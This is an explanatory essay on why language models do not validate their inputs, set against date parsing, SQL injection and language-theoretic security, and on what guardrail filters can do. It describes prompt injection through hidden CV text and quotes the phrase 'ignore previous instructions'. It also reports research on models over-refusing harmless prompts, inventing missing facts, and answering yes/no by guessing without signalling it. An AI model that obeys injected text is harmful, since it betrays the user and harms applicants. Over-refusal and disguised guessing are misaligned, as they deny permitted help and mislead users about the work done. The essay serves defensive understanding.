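# Why language models read their inputs without checking them, and how far guardrail filters can help

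## Reading an input and checking an input

Input validation means checking whether a program's input is what its author expected, and rejecting it if not. Most websites do this. For example, a form will reject a telephone number entered in the email field. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has no comparable check. It accepts almost any text, works out a possible meaning, and writes a reply. Companies now use LLMs to process job applications, emails and web pages from strangers, some of whom want the model to do things its owner does not. Someone therefore has to ensure that what reaches the model is acceptable, or judge a supplier's claim that it is.

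### A date that does not exist

Suppose a guest types 31/02/2027 as the arrival date on a hotel's booking form. The program first parses the text, which means it works out the structure (day 31, month 2, year 2027). Then it validates the result, which means it checks whether the input meets a specification, a definition written in advance of which inputs are acceptable. February 2027 has 28 days, so the program rejects the date and asks for another.

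MDN's *Input validation*, a guide for web developers, divides validation into a syntactic check of whether the input has the right format and a semantic check of whether its content is within the expected bounds. For example, 31 February can have the right format for a date but fails the semantic check because the day doesn't exist. OWASP's *C5* (2018), part of a checklist from a software security nonprofit, gives a semantic rule that involves two fields: a start date must come before the end date. MDN advises writing such rules as an allowlist, which accepts only listed values, rather than a denylist, which refuses only listed values. Both handle anticipated inputs the same way, but only an allowlist refuses the inputs nobody anticipated, which are the ones attackers look for.

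Programs can also parse without validating. JavaScript's built-in date constructor, given the numbers for 31 February 2027, returns 3 March and raises no error. The programmer Alexis King sets a stricter standard in *Parse, don’t validate* (2019). King defines a parser as a function that turns less structured input into more structured output. It must be able to fail, because some inputs have no corresponding output. Mathematicians call such a function partial. By "don't validate", King means that a check shouldn't discard the information it produces, not that programs should accept bad input. The failure should also come early, before any other code acts on the data. A program that spreads its checks across later stages may act on the first half of an input before finding that the second half is bad.

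Now suppose the guest writes "arriving 31 February, two nights" to the hotel's chatbot instead. The model may take this to mean the end of February, treat it as a slip for 31 January, or answer that there is no such date and ask again. A good receptionist might do any of these, but the model composes each reply, and a differently worded message could produce a different one. The model parses the message only in a loose sense, since it builds no explicit tree of the sentence's structure, and it does not validate the date.

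In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan repeat a story about an AI ordering system at Taco Bell that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water. The order was clear, but a form with a maximum quantity would have rejected it.

### From prompt to next token

A recruiter uses an LLM to score whether each candidate's CV meets the job's requirements. One candidate has hidden text in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, this is prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), a post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National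 Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

The software begins by assembling the prompt, which is all the text the model receives for one response. Here it contains the developer's standing instructions, the recruiter's request and the CV. Role tags mark where each piece came from. OpenAI's guide to the format of its gpt-oss models (2025) defines five roles: system, developer, user, assistant (the model itself) and tool. Every message opens with a start marker and the name of a role. Another marker separates this header from the content, and an end marker closes the message. The roles also determine which instructions take priority when they conflict, with system at the top and tool output at the bottom. The CV might arrive inside a user message or as the output of a tool that opened the file.

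The pieces, tagged or not, now form one continuous sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a widely used software library, states that a chat model, like any other model of its type, continues a sequence of tokens. If the software leaves out the tag that opens the model's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

Next, a tokenizer cuts the sequence into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) shows the usual method on a toy alphabet of a, b and c. In the string abcababc, the most common neighbouring pair is ab, so the method replaces it with a new symbol, d, and the string becomes dcddc. The most common pair is now dc. Replacing it with e gives ede, which has three symbols instead of the original eight. Repeating this procedure over a large body of text produces a vocabulary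 of tens of thousands of tokens.

A date parser can fail on the word "banana", but a tokenizer can be built to accept any text. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2, describes a vocabulary that starts from the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. The model could therefore assign a probability to any string of Unicode, the standard character set for the world's scripts, including misspellings, gibberish and text in the CV that a human reader would never see.

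The one real check at this stage is on the role tags. An outsider could type the characters of a tag into a message to fake a change of speaker. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relays the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's explanation of the danger and describes a remedy. Each genuine tag has a reserved number (32001 for the assistant tag in one small Microsoft model), and the tokenizer can encode the same characters in untrusted text as six ordinary tokens instead. Willison adds that many implementations fail to do this. OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, by default raises an error on any text that matches a tag, because such text can trick a model, according to comments in the copy of the code that GeneNetwork hosts. Programmers can switch the error off, as PyTorch's torchtune library does, and encode the matching text as plain text. Software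 can enforce these rules because they specify exactly which markers to look for, but they don't cover the hidden sentence in the CV, which is ordinary English with no markers.

The last step is prediction. Write V for the vocabulary and L for the longest sequence the model can handle. For every sequence of tokens shorter than L, in the account that Baptista and colleagues give, the model returns a probability distribution over V:

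$$(f_1, \dots, f_{m-1}) \;\mapsto\; \pi(\,\cdot \mid f_1, \dots, f_{m-1}), \qquad m \le L$$

The model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the probabilities add up to one. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until it picks a token that signals the end. The booking form's function can return an error instead of a date, but the model's function returns a probability distribution for every prompt within the length limit and has no value that means "invalid input".

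A sample prompt from Hugging Face illustrates the consequence. It tells a model to talk like a pirate and then asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model answers, in pirate dialect, that helicopters are flying machines and a human can eat none. This is a reasonable reply in conversation, but a program expecting an error code would have to work out from the text that the question was a bad one. Adding a schema, which formally describes the answer's layout, to the prompt does not solve this problem. OpenAI warns that a schema in the prompt only influences what the model writes; a developer who wants a guarantee has to enforce the schema with separate code while the model generates.

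### Refusals

A chatbot refuses a request by generating tokens, as it does for any other reply, although from outside the refusal can look like validation. Training has made refusals probable after certain kinds of prompt. During fine-tuning, which follows the main training, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals. The model generalises from these examples, but not always as the developers intended.

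In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), two open models of seven and eight billion parameters resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts after safety fine-tuning, but they also rejected more than 20% of prompts that merely sounded toxic. In a smaller model, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% even on normal prompts during the early and middle phases of training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces such errors to harmless wording that appeared alongside harmful requests in the training data. Its method removes the openly harmful words from a training example and treats the remaining text as a possible trigger. In the models' internal representations, the harmless requests they rejected were closer to these possible triggers than the ones they accepted.

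The wording of refusals in training can affect which requests a model refuses. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on refusals that opened with a stock statement of refusal with models trained on refusals that gave only the reasons. The stock openings led to more refusals of harmless requests, and even a neutral template with no safety language had this effect. The booking form, by contrast, checks dates against a specification, so rewording its error message does not change which dates it rejects.

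OpenAI has since moved away from treating refusal as a gate. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the method behind GPT-5, which rewards helpful answers and penalises unsafe ones in proportion to their severity, so it assesses the output instead of the intent behind the input. In OpenAI's comparisons with its earlier model o3, this improved helpfulness, as well as safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. It is probably the better way to train a chatbot, but it is further from input validation.

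### Why SQL injection had a cure

Attackers were hiding instructions in data before language models existed. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a careless website builds its query by inserting the visitor's text directly into a line of SQL. The query might look for a customer whose surname matches the visitor's text, which the website places between quotation marks. A visitor who types a quotation mark ends the surname early, and the database treats the rest of the text as part of the command. David C notes that this attack, called SQL injection, has been around for nearly 30 years and can let an attacker extract or alter an entire database.

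Input validation only partly protects against SQL injection. It works well for the account number in OWASP's example, where a rule of exactly four digits leaves an attacker very little to work with. But a surname field has to accept O'Brien, and in SQL that apostrophe is a quotation mark. MDN therefore calls validation a useful first line of defence, but not the primary one.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and the database fixes the command's structure before it handles that text. The text is sent separately and treated only as a value to compare with the surnames on file. If a visitor types a valid SQL command, the database searches for it as a surname. This works without anyone defining which surnames are acceptable. According to David C, the attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

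An engineer who remembers this will want to do the same for prompts, with the instructions in one place and the CV in another. David C argues that a model has no separate places to put them. A database engine handles commands and values by different mechanisms, so engineers could enforce the separation. An LLM only predicts the next token from all the text before it. Developers can mark the data or train the model to rank instructions above it, but the model still has no underlying mechanism that separates the two. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection, and prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges induces to misuse its own. The resulting practical advice is mostly about limiting what the model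 can do.

This argument is based on how models work and is not a proof. Role tags with reserved numbers give the model a reliable signal of where each piece of text came from. But no mechanism guarantees that the model's prediction will follow the signal, and only testing can show how often it does. Schneier and Raghavan call prompt injection unsolvable in their essay, but they then concede, with better support, that nobody knows whether a model that handles trusted commands and untrusted inputs in one channel could be immune.

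The boundary is missing because Radford and colleagues wanted a general system. They observed that language can express a task, its input and its output as a single sequence of symbols. A translation exercise becomes the words "translate to french", then the English text, then the French. A model that learns to continue such sequences can do a task it wasn't built for, from a description in the same text as the material. Their byte-based vocabulary also made the system more general, because earlier systems had restricted which strings they could represent. The recruiter benefits from both choices. CVs come in every layout, with spelling mistakes and career breaks that take a paragraph to explain, and a program that required one fixed format would reject most honest candidates. The drawback, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026),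 is that the same natural language can carry a user's intent, untrusted evidence, instructions and manipulation.

### Jailbreaks and guardrail filters

Writers, including Schneier and Raghavan, often use "prompt injection" to cover jailbreaks as well. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt that gets the model to break its developer's rules, for instance by asking for forbidden instructions in the form of a story. In the CV case, the user is the victim, because the recruiter asked for a fair score and a third party's text steered the model. This difference matters when designing a check. Some requests are unacceptable whoever makes them, but "Approve this candidate for interview" is a proper instruction from the recruiter and an attack when it comes from the CV. A check that looks only at the words cannot tell the two apart.

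Many operators try to address both problems with a guardrail filter, a separate component that reads inputs before they reach the model, or outputs after they leave it, and passes or blocks them. Such a filter is post hoc, meaning that engineers add it after the model has been trained. Unlike refusal training, it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so an operator can install, tune or replace it without touching the model, which may belong to another company. The filter also gives a verdict, pass or block, which the model's own function lacks, but someone still has to specify which CVs it should block.

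## Writing down what a valid input is

Before a filter can check CVs, someone has to define an acceptable CV. The most developed theory of how to write such definitions is language-theoretic security (LangSec), which Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and others worked out for network software around 2011. It works very well for a date field but only partly for a prompt.

### Inputs as a formal language

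In mathematics, a formal language is a set of strings. The set can be infinite, but its definition must settle whether any given string belongs to it. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues propose that programmers treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language. The input-handling code is then a recognizer, a program that decides whether a string belongs to the set. They also make the stronger claim that nobody can make a system secure in practice if its valid inputs are not simple to parse.

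In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues turn the theory into working rules. The programmer writes a grammar for the acceptable inputs, keeps it as simple as the job allows, and checks the whole input against it before any other code acts on any part. A complete specification fixes the character set and each field's meaning, permitted content, length and position. The hotel's arrival date, for example, might have to be ten characters long, with slashes in the third and sixth places and digits elsewhere, and name a day that exists and has not passed. Poll (2024) points out in *Secure Input Handling* that which dates are valid depends on what the field is for. A booking form should refuse past dates, while a date-of-birth field should refuse future ones.

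To estimate how much the rules would help, Momot and colleagues reviewed the 47 vulnerabilities reported between January 2015 and June 2016 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They judged that 35 were errors in reading input that the rules would have prevented. The other 12 mostly concerned cryptography or the timing of parallel operations. The researchers support the theory and classified the vulnerabilities in hindsight, for only one library, so the proportion may not hold for other software.

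LangSec also rejects a famous piece of engineering advice. In his specification for TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, Jon Postel told programmers to "be liberal in what you accept from others". Sassaman and colleagues object that this helps programs work together but makes their parsing less consistent. Momot and colleagues want code to reject faulty input instead of repairing it, because attackers can use the repair to activate something harmful. By LangSec's standards, guessing what a guest means by 31 February, as the hotel chatbot does, is a defect.

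### From four digits to the halting problem

LangSec measures simplicity with the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by how powerful a machine must be to recognise them. Regular languages, such as the set of all four-digit account numbers, are at the bottom. A recogniser for a regular language needs only a fixed amount of memory, however long the language's strings get.

Balanced brackets form a context-free language, which includes `(())` but not `(()`. Brackets can nest to any depth, so a recognizer needs a stack, a memory that grows and shrinks with the nesting, to track how many are still open. JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, nests in the same way. Sassaman and colleagues recommend against input languages more complex than context-free ones.

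Recognizing a context-sensitive language can take more than a single stack. The usual example is a run of a's followed by equally many b's and equally many c's, such as aabbcc. A single stack can match the b's against the a's, but doing so uses up the stored count, leaving nothing to check the c's against. A program can still decide whether an input belongs to the language, using memory proportional to the input's length.

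The recursively enumerable languages, at the top, need a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. One of them is the set of all programs that eventually stop. A recognizer can run a program and answer yes when it stops, but if the program is still running after a year, that doesn't show whether it will ever stop. No other method works for every program either. If a checker always gave the right answer, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The checker's answer about this program would then be wrong. The set is therefore undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the correct yes-or-no answer for every string in finite time.

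An input can be easy to parse and still have this problem. Momot and colleagues distinguish the complexity of an input's syntax from how much computation its meaning can express. A browser can quickly check that a script on a web page is well formed. But Rice's theorem extends the halting result to every non-trivial question about what programs do, so no checker can detect malicious scripts with certainty. SQL acquired the same problem when a new clause for recursive queries let it express any computation. Sassaman and colleagues recommend that programmers stop trying to judge arbitrary SQL, and instead define the small subset that one application needs and generate a parser for only that subset.

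### A prompt as a program

Prompts form a trivial formal language. Every string within the length limit is valid, so a recognizer could accept it without reading its contents. The difficulty is entirely in what the string means, as with the script on the web page.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove how much computing power that meaning can carry. They construct a single transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, that can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. Write Γ for the network, φ for the function, π for the prompt that encodes φ, and x for the input:

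$$\mathrm{readout}\big(\mathrm{generate}_{\Gamma}(\pi_{\varphi}\cdot \mathrm{tokenize}(x))\big)=\varphi(x)$$

The proof uses a very simple machine designed for the purpose, with two tapes of zeros and ones and seven kinds of instruction, such as "move left" and "write 1". The prompt lists the machine's instructions, and the network carries them out one at a time, recording each step in the text it generates. It can work out what is on the tapes from that text. The prompt is then literally a program, so LangSec's warning about Turing-complete input languages applies in full.

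The result is weaker for a deployed model. Qiu and colleagues built their network by hand, assumed exact arithmetic and let it generate text without limit, whereas a commercial model rounds its numbers and has a maximum length. Momot and colleagues concede the same about real computers in general, because the halting question becomes decidable with finite memory, though answering it is often impractical.

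Nobody has defined the set of CVs that are safe to show a model, and this is probably a bigger obstacle for the recruiter than undecidability. Even an undecidable set has a definition, and any theorem about filters has to start by assuming a definition of the safe CVs.

### Shotgun parsers

Momot and colleagues use the term "shotgun parsing" for the scattered checks that King advises against. The programmer spreads checks through the processing code and hopes that one of them will catch each bad input. A hotel program written this way might charge the guest's card and send a confirmation before a check during room allocation rejects a booking for 31 February. Of the 35 avoidable OpenSSL vulnerabilities, 13 seemed to come mainly from shotgun parsing. Another 11 came from code that processed invalid input or failed to reject it.

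An LLM resembles a shotgun parser in that no boundary separates checking from processing, because it produces refusals in the same way as any other reply. Momot and colleagues describe the accidental "validator" in an SQL injection as "not deliberate but rather emergent", which is also a fair description of a refusal.

The comparison is less useful for working out a fix. An engineer can move the scattered checks in a shotgun parser to the front, but a model has no separate checks to move. *LangSec revisited* (Poll, 2018) raises a similar doubt about databases. A database exists to process what the application sends it, so some parsing at that late stage may be unavoidable. The recruiter has the same problem, because the model has to read the CV to score it.

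### Weird machines

*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) describes an attack on software as a program written in crafted input. The input makes fragments of the target's own code run in combinations nobody planned, and the fragments serve as an instruction set. The paper calls the resulting accidental computer a weird machine.

Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, finds LangSec's use of the term loose and gives it an exact definition. The definition starts from the machine the developer intended, with its states and the permitted moves between them. The actual program imitates this machine on a real processor. Each state of the processor then represents an intended state, or lies on the way from one intended state to another, or does neither, in which case it is weird:

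$$Q_{\text{cpu}} = Q_{\text{sane}} \;\dot\cup\; Q_{\text{trans}} \;\dot\cup\; Q_{\text{weird}}$$

Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under a password that is a 32-bit number. The specification includes the security property that an attacker who makes n attempts should obtain a given secret with probability at most n/2³². Dullien writes the server twice and imagines an attacker who can flip one bit of its memory. He proves that the version that keeps its data in a plain array withstands this attacker, but the version that uses linked lists, in which each entry stores the location of the next, does not. The proof depends on having the intended machine and the security property in writing. Dullien argues that nobody can define a software flaw without referring to what the bug-free program would have been.

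No such reference exists for an LLM, because its developers never wrote down the intended reply to each CV. "Weird state" therefore has no exact meaning for a model, however odd its behaviour. Prompt injection doesn't require a malfunction either, since the model is following an instruction, as its developers trained it to do. Poll observes that in injection attacks the weird machine is "often not quite so weird", since an SQL database under attack is correctly running a query. These attacks use a feature that developers built deliberately and accidentally exposed to strangers, so removing bugs will not stop them. LangSec fits a model's output more naturally than its input, and von Hippel and Miyazono apply it to outputs and tool calls in *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*.

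### Sorting the requirements for a CV

Even programmers use the word "validation" loosely. InvenioRDM's *Sanitize input data*, a guide for developers of research repositories, notes that it can refer to syntax, semantics or pragmatics. In linguistics, pragmatics concerns what a speaker is doing with words in a particular situation. A recruiter's requirements divide roughly this way. The limits in the table are only illustrative.

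| Requirement | What it concerns | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A PDF under 5 MB | Form | A program |
| At most 20,000 characters, all from a listed set | Form | A program |
| No text too small or pale to see | Form | A program, once someone picks a threshold |
| Each job starts before it ends | Form, if the dates have their own fields | A program |
| Relevant experience | Judgement | A recruiter, or a model with some error rate |
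| No attempt to manipulate the score | Intent | No test of the text alone |
| No instruction to the reader | Intent or effect | No agreed test |

Even the rules about form need some care. MDN recommends accepting only listed file types, identified by extension, and checking the filename first because the user supplies the filename too. A strict character set would exclude invisible characters, but Persian spelling uses one of them. The rule about dates works on an application form with a box for each date. In a CV with a free layout, a program first has to find the dates and decide which job each belongs to, and the recruiter wanted the LLM for that sort of interpretation.

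The rule against invisible text addresses a problem described in LangSec. Sassaman and colleagues report that when different programs read one security certificate listing several website names, OpenSSL returned only the first name, Internet Explorer accepted two of the others, and Firefox accepted every possible name. They call such differences parser differentials. A CV with hidden text creates one between the recruiter, who sees the page, and the model, which receives the extracted text. When two parts of Android read the contents of an app package differently, the eventual fix included using the same parser for both. The equivalent for CVs is to give the model only the text the recruiter can see, though the model would still receive any instructions written in visible text.

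"Relevant experience" is a different kind of requirement, because two good recruiters can disagree about whether five years of teaching counts towards a training job. Written guidance will reduce the disagreement, and the employer can measure what remains. Errors here are ordinary hiring mistakes, some of which the employer already accepts.

### "Contains no instruction to the reader"

A program can't reliably check this rule by searching for banned phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". It would block a security engineer whose CV says, "Showed that a recruitment chatbot obeyed the words 'ignore previous instructions' in an applicant's file, and helped fix it", even though that is relevant experience. It would also miss an attacker who expresses the same command in words that aren't on the list.

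Banning all commands is no better. It would reject harmless instructions to the reader, such as "Please call after 6 pm." It would also allow a false statement that the hiring manager has already approved the candidate, even though that statement might have the same effect as a command.

A rule against text meant to influence the decision would prohibit every CV. The employer objects to influence by improper means, but the file doesn't show the applicant's purpose, and an honest engineer and an attacker could submit the same sentence.

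That leaves effect. Let M be the model, p the rest of the prompt and x the CV. The acceptable CVs are then

$$A_{M,p}=\{\,x : \text{the recruiter would accept } M\text{'s reply to } p\cdot x\,\}$$

This resembles a formal language, except that it changes whenever the supplier updates the model or the recruiter rewords the request. The software also picks tokens using probabilities, so the same CV can produce an acceptable reply on one run and an unacceptable one on the next. A person still has to judge whether "would accept" applies.

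Intent and effect can also conflict, because the model might follow the sentence that the engineer was only quoting. Judged by intent, the CV is valid even though it misled the employer's system, but judging by effect means an honest applicant loses an interview because of a weakness in the employer's software. By the reasoning in Poll's lecture notes, O'Brien is a valid name even if its apostrophe causes trouble in the database, and the engineer's CV has as good a claim to be valid.

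An operator can at least write an exact rule about where each piece of text came from. *Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) labels each segment of a prompt with its content type and a trust rating, and adds a cryptographic signature so that a program can detect tampering. In 300 test cases on models from two providers, injections succeeded 260 times without the labels and never with them. The true success rate for similar attacks could still be as high as about 1%, and an attacker who studies the labels may do better. Current models also have no built-in understanding of the labels, so Peh had to explain them in the prompt, and as with role tags, nothing guarantees that the model will comply.

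### Specifications and policies

A specification of form determines in advance whether each input is valid, so two programmers who implement it separately should produce programs that agree on every file. A policy about meaning describes what the operator wants in words such as "harmful", "manipulative" or "relevant", which somebody has to interpret for each input.

Operators of LLM systems can usually specify an input's permitted file types and maximum length exactly, but for its contents they usually have only a policy, such as "no prompt injection". They lack an exact specification for the contents because they have chosen to accept free-form text, which is mostly why companies buy LLMs. CVE Find's *CWE-20 Detail*, which reproduces an entry from a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that input validation is not always sufficient, especially when a program must accept free-form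 text.

A policy is still worth having, and worked examples such as the engineer's CV make it more consistent. But a supplier whose product "validates prompts" against a policy is selling an estimate of how the policy applies. A buyer can test this by asking for the definition of a valid input and having two people separately apply it to twenty borderline CVs. If they disagree on several, no program can match both of them, and the buyer needs to know whose reading the supplier used to count errors.

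## Testing whether the model itself checks

Researchers often find that a model can identify a defect in its input when asked about it, but carries on regardless when its task is something else. If a supplier cannot define a valid CV and says the product doesn't need a definition because a capable model will notice when something is wrong, these findings are evidence against that claim.

### Contradictory and incomplete requests

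Suppose a user asks for an email of exactly five sentences and adds, further down, that it must contain at least ten. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built 100 requests for emails, stories, reviews and similar texts, and added contradictions like this one. Annotators revised any contradictions that were open to interpretation, such as a "brief" email of 150 to 200 words.

When the researchers asked models whether a request contained a contradiction, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had an F1 score of 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%, against about 49% for random guessing. F1 scores fall when a model misses contradictions or reports ones that aren't there. When the researchers asked the models to write the requested text, GPT-4o did so without mentioning the problem in 97.5% of requests with one or two contradictions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, but it alerted the user in only 45% of cases, usually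 by asking for clarification.

Something similar happens when a request leaves out a fact. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave unanswerable maths problems to five small open reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. One problem asked for the value of an expression containing the symbol ⊗ without defining it. The prompt included instructions to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but the models did so in only 17% to 54% of cases. Sometimes a model invented the missing fact, such as a handling charge of $9.99. Other times it kept going over the same reasoning until it reached the length limit.

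Liu and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to tell whether a problem was solvable from the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally for each token. By the end of the working, its accuracy was above 80% for most of the models. The accuracy rose as the working went on, which suggests the classifier wasn't only detecting odd wording in the altered problems, since that wording is there from the start. So the models probably did compute something about the flaw that their answers didn't reflect. The researchers also used the classifier as a checker, separate from the model, that monitored the working and intervened. Correct "I don't know" replies rose to between 61% and 78%, with little change in accuracy on solvable problems.

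These models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, but size may not be the main problem. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a broader test that included leading models of the time, found that larger models were no better at declining to answer. Results ranged from near perfect on one set of questions to near zero on another.

*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) suggests that a model that answers an unanswerable question has in effect answered a different one. The hotel chatbot does this if it takes 31 February to mean the 28th. Under LangSec, it should reject the date, but rejection isn't always better. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) trains models to ask for the missing fact or to give an answer that depends on it, and ranks both above a generic refusal. The user learns from either reply that something was wrong with the request.

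### Judging a string against a grammar

An operator could first ask the model, in a separate request, whether an input is valid. The results from *ConInstruct* suggest this would help a lot. But the answer is only as reliable as the model's judgement, which researchers can measure most clearly where an exact specification exists and a program can determine the right answer.

In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) generated 200 random context-free grammars, which are lists of replacement rules. For example, the start symbol S might become A B, A might become "x" and B might become "y", so the grammar can produce the string "xy". The researchers gave each model a grammar and a string of up to 50 symbols, and asked whether the grammar could produce the string. Guessing would be right half the time. OpenAI's o3 was right 70.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 53.9%. Several models did well on small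 grammars and short strings, but all of them fell to about chance as the grammars approached 500 rules.

A standard parsing algorithm solves every one of these problems. For a grammar with G rules and a string of length ℓ, its running time grows in proportion to

$$G\cdot \ell^{3}$$

so a string twice as long takes about eight times the work. The models' working should therefore have become much longer as the strings grew. It did at first, but it peaked at around a tenth of the permitted length and then got shorter. In the GPT-4.1 family, whose working is visible, the models increasingly stopped applying the rules and guessed from features such as the string's length. On the longest strings GPT-4.1-mini said yes to nearly everything, while GPT-4.1 mostly said no. A user who saw only the final "yes" or "no" couldn't tell a derivation from a guess.

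The invalid strings in RELIC were random sequences of symbols, which are easier to reject than a valid string with one small error. *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) used more realistic errors, such as mismatched brackets. Its strings were short programs for a simulated robot, with instructions nested up to ten deep. It also replaced familiar keywords such as "loop" with meaningless tokens, so the models had to rely on the grammar in the prompt. Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, judged 92% of 200 programs correctly. GPT-5-mini judged 83.5% correctly, and the larger GPT-5.2 only 75%, which is too inaccurate for a validator.

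Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) set harder tasks in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*. A typical task describes an abstract machine and asks how many steps it takes on a given string, where it stops and what marks it leaves. The best of 12 models, o3, got 56.3% of the individual parts right and got every part right in 27.8% of the 115 tasks. The 27.8% figure is not comparable with a yes-or-no score. The speed comparison is more useful to an operator. Ordinary programs did each task in under a thousandth of a second, while o3 took between 21 and 77 seconds on average, depending on the type of language.

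Newer models have replaced most of those in these tests and probably score higher. A model that can run code can do better still by calling a parser. The verdict is then as reliable as the parser, but the model still determines whether to call it, which text to pass and what to do with the result. A developer can remove that uncertainty by running the parser before the model receives anything.

### Instructions and data

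A parser can check whether a CV has the right format, but it cannot predict whether the model will treat a sentence in the CV as a command. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, give an example with no attacker. They told Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model, to summarise some emails and never to act on requests inside them. One friendly email asked the recipient to confirm receipt by replying, and the model issued a command to send the reply.

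To measure this tendency, Zverev and colleagues place the same test question either among the instructions, where the model should answer it, or in the data, where it shouldn't. Write s for the task, d for the data, x for the test question and g for the model, which takes instructions and data and returns a probability distribution over replies. The separation score is

$$\mathrm{sep}(g)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)}\,D\big(g(s,\;x+d),\;g(s+x,\;d)\big)$$

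where D measures how much two distributions differ and the average runs over many combinations of task, data and question. A model that simply joined its instructions and data together would score zero, because moving the question from one to the other would change nothing.

Nobody can list every possible reply, so the researchers estimate the score with giveaway words. In one case, the task is to judge whether a sentence about a product launch is positive or negative, and the data ends with a request to say what a group of crows is called. If the reply contains "murder", the model has answered the question. The practical score considers only the cases in which the model answered the question when it appeared in the instructions. It is the share of those cases in which the model did not answer the same question when it appeared in the data.

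Across 9,160 cases, GPT-4 scored 20.8%, so it answered about four in five of the questions it should not have answered. Google's small Gemma-2B scored highest of the nine models, at 73.2%, but it answered only 36.7% of the questions placed in its instructions. Zverev and colleagues suspect that small models separate instructions from data better partly because they struggle to do two things at once.

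The basic test may be too harsh. It puts the data in the user's message, which developers train models to obey, and someone who pastes in a text that ends with a question may well want an answer. When the researchers explained in the prompt which part was data, GPT-4's score rose to 95.3%. GPT-4 had helped to write the test cases, which may have raised its score, and it still answered hundreds of questions in the data. All nine models are now old, so the study's method is more useful than its scores.

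*Control Illusion*, a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues, concerns a different boundary, the one between the developer's system message and the user's message. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell cite it among several studies in which swapping instructions between the two messages often left the output unchanged. They point out that outputs alone can't explain why. The model might have no usable internal record of where the text came from, or it might have one that doesn't affect the reply.

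### Role probes

To tell these explanations apart, Ye and colleagues built role probes, which are classifiers that read a model's activations, like the one that Liu and colleagues used. They took passages of ordinary web text and made several copies of each, every copy wrapped in the tags of a different role: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning or its answer. They then trained a probe to predict from a token's activations which tags surrounded it. The wording was identical in every copy, so the probe could learn only from the effect of the tags. For a token t with activations $h_t$, the probe gives each role r a score:

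$$\mathrm{score}_r(t)=P(r\mid h_t)$$

Ye and colleagues tried the probes on a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning, and the user's messages scored 3% on the same measure. With every tag deleted, the reasoning still scored 83%. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, as if a user had typed all of it, the reasoning again scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The probes responded to writing style even though they had learned only from tags.

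This was one conversation with one model. In a larger test, Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations and compared the users' messages in their correct tags with the same messages in tool tags. A command inside a CV that a tool has opened is also in tool tags.

| Model | User score, in user tags | User score, in tool tags | Tool score, in user tags | Tool score, in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
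| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 4.1% | 19.5% |

All four models' activations for text in tool tags looked mostly like those for a user's message. If the activations depended only on the tags, the text would score close to 0% as user text and close to 100% as tool output.

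Tool tags raised the tool score by 6 to 15 percentage points in every model, which doesn't support the statement Ye and colleagues make in places that the models ignore the tags. The probes also could not have learned anything from passages that differed only in their tags if the tags had left no trace. The results show that style affects the probe's reading more than the tags do. A model might also hold information about the tags in another form, which a probe trained on neutral text would miss.

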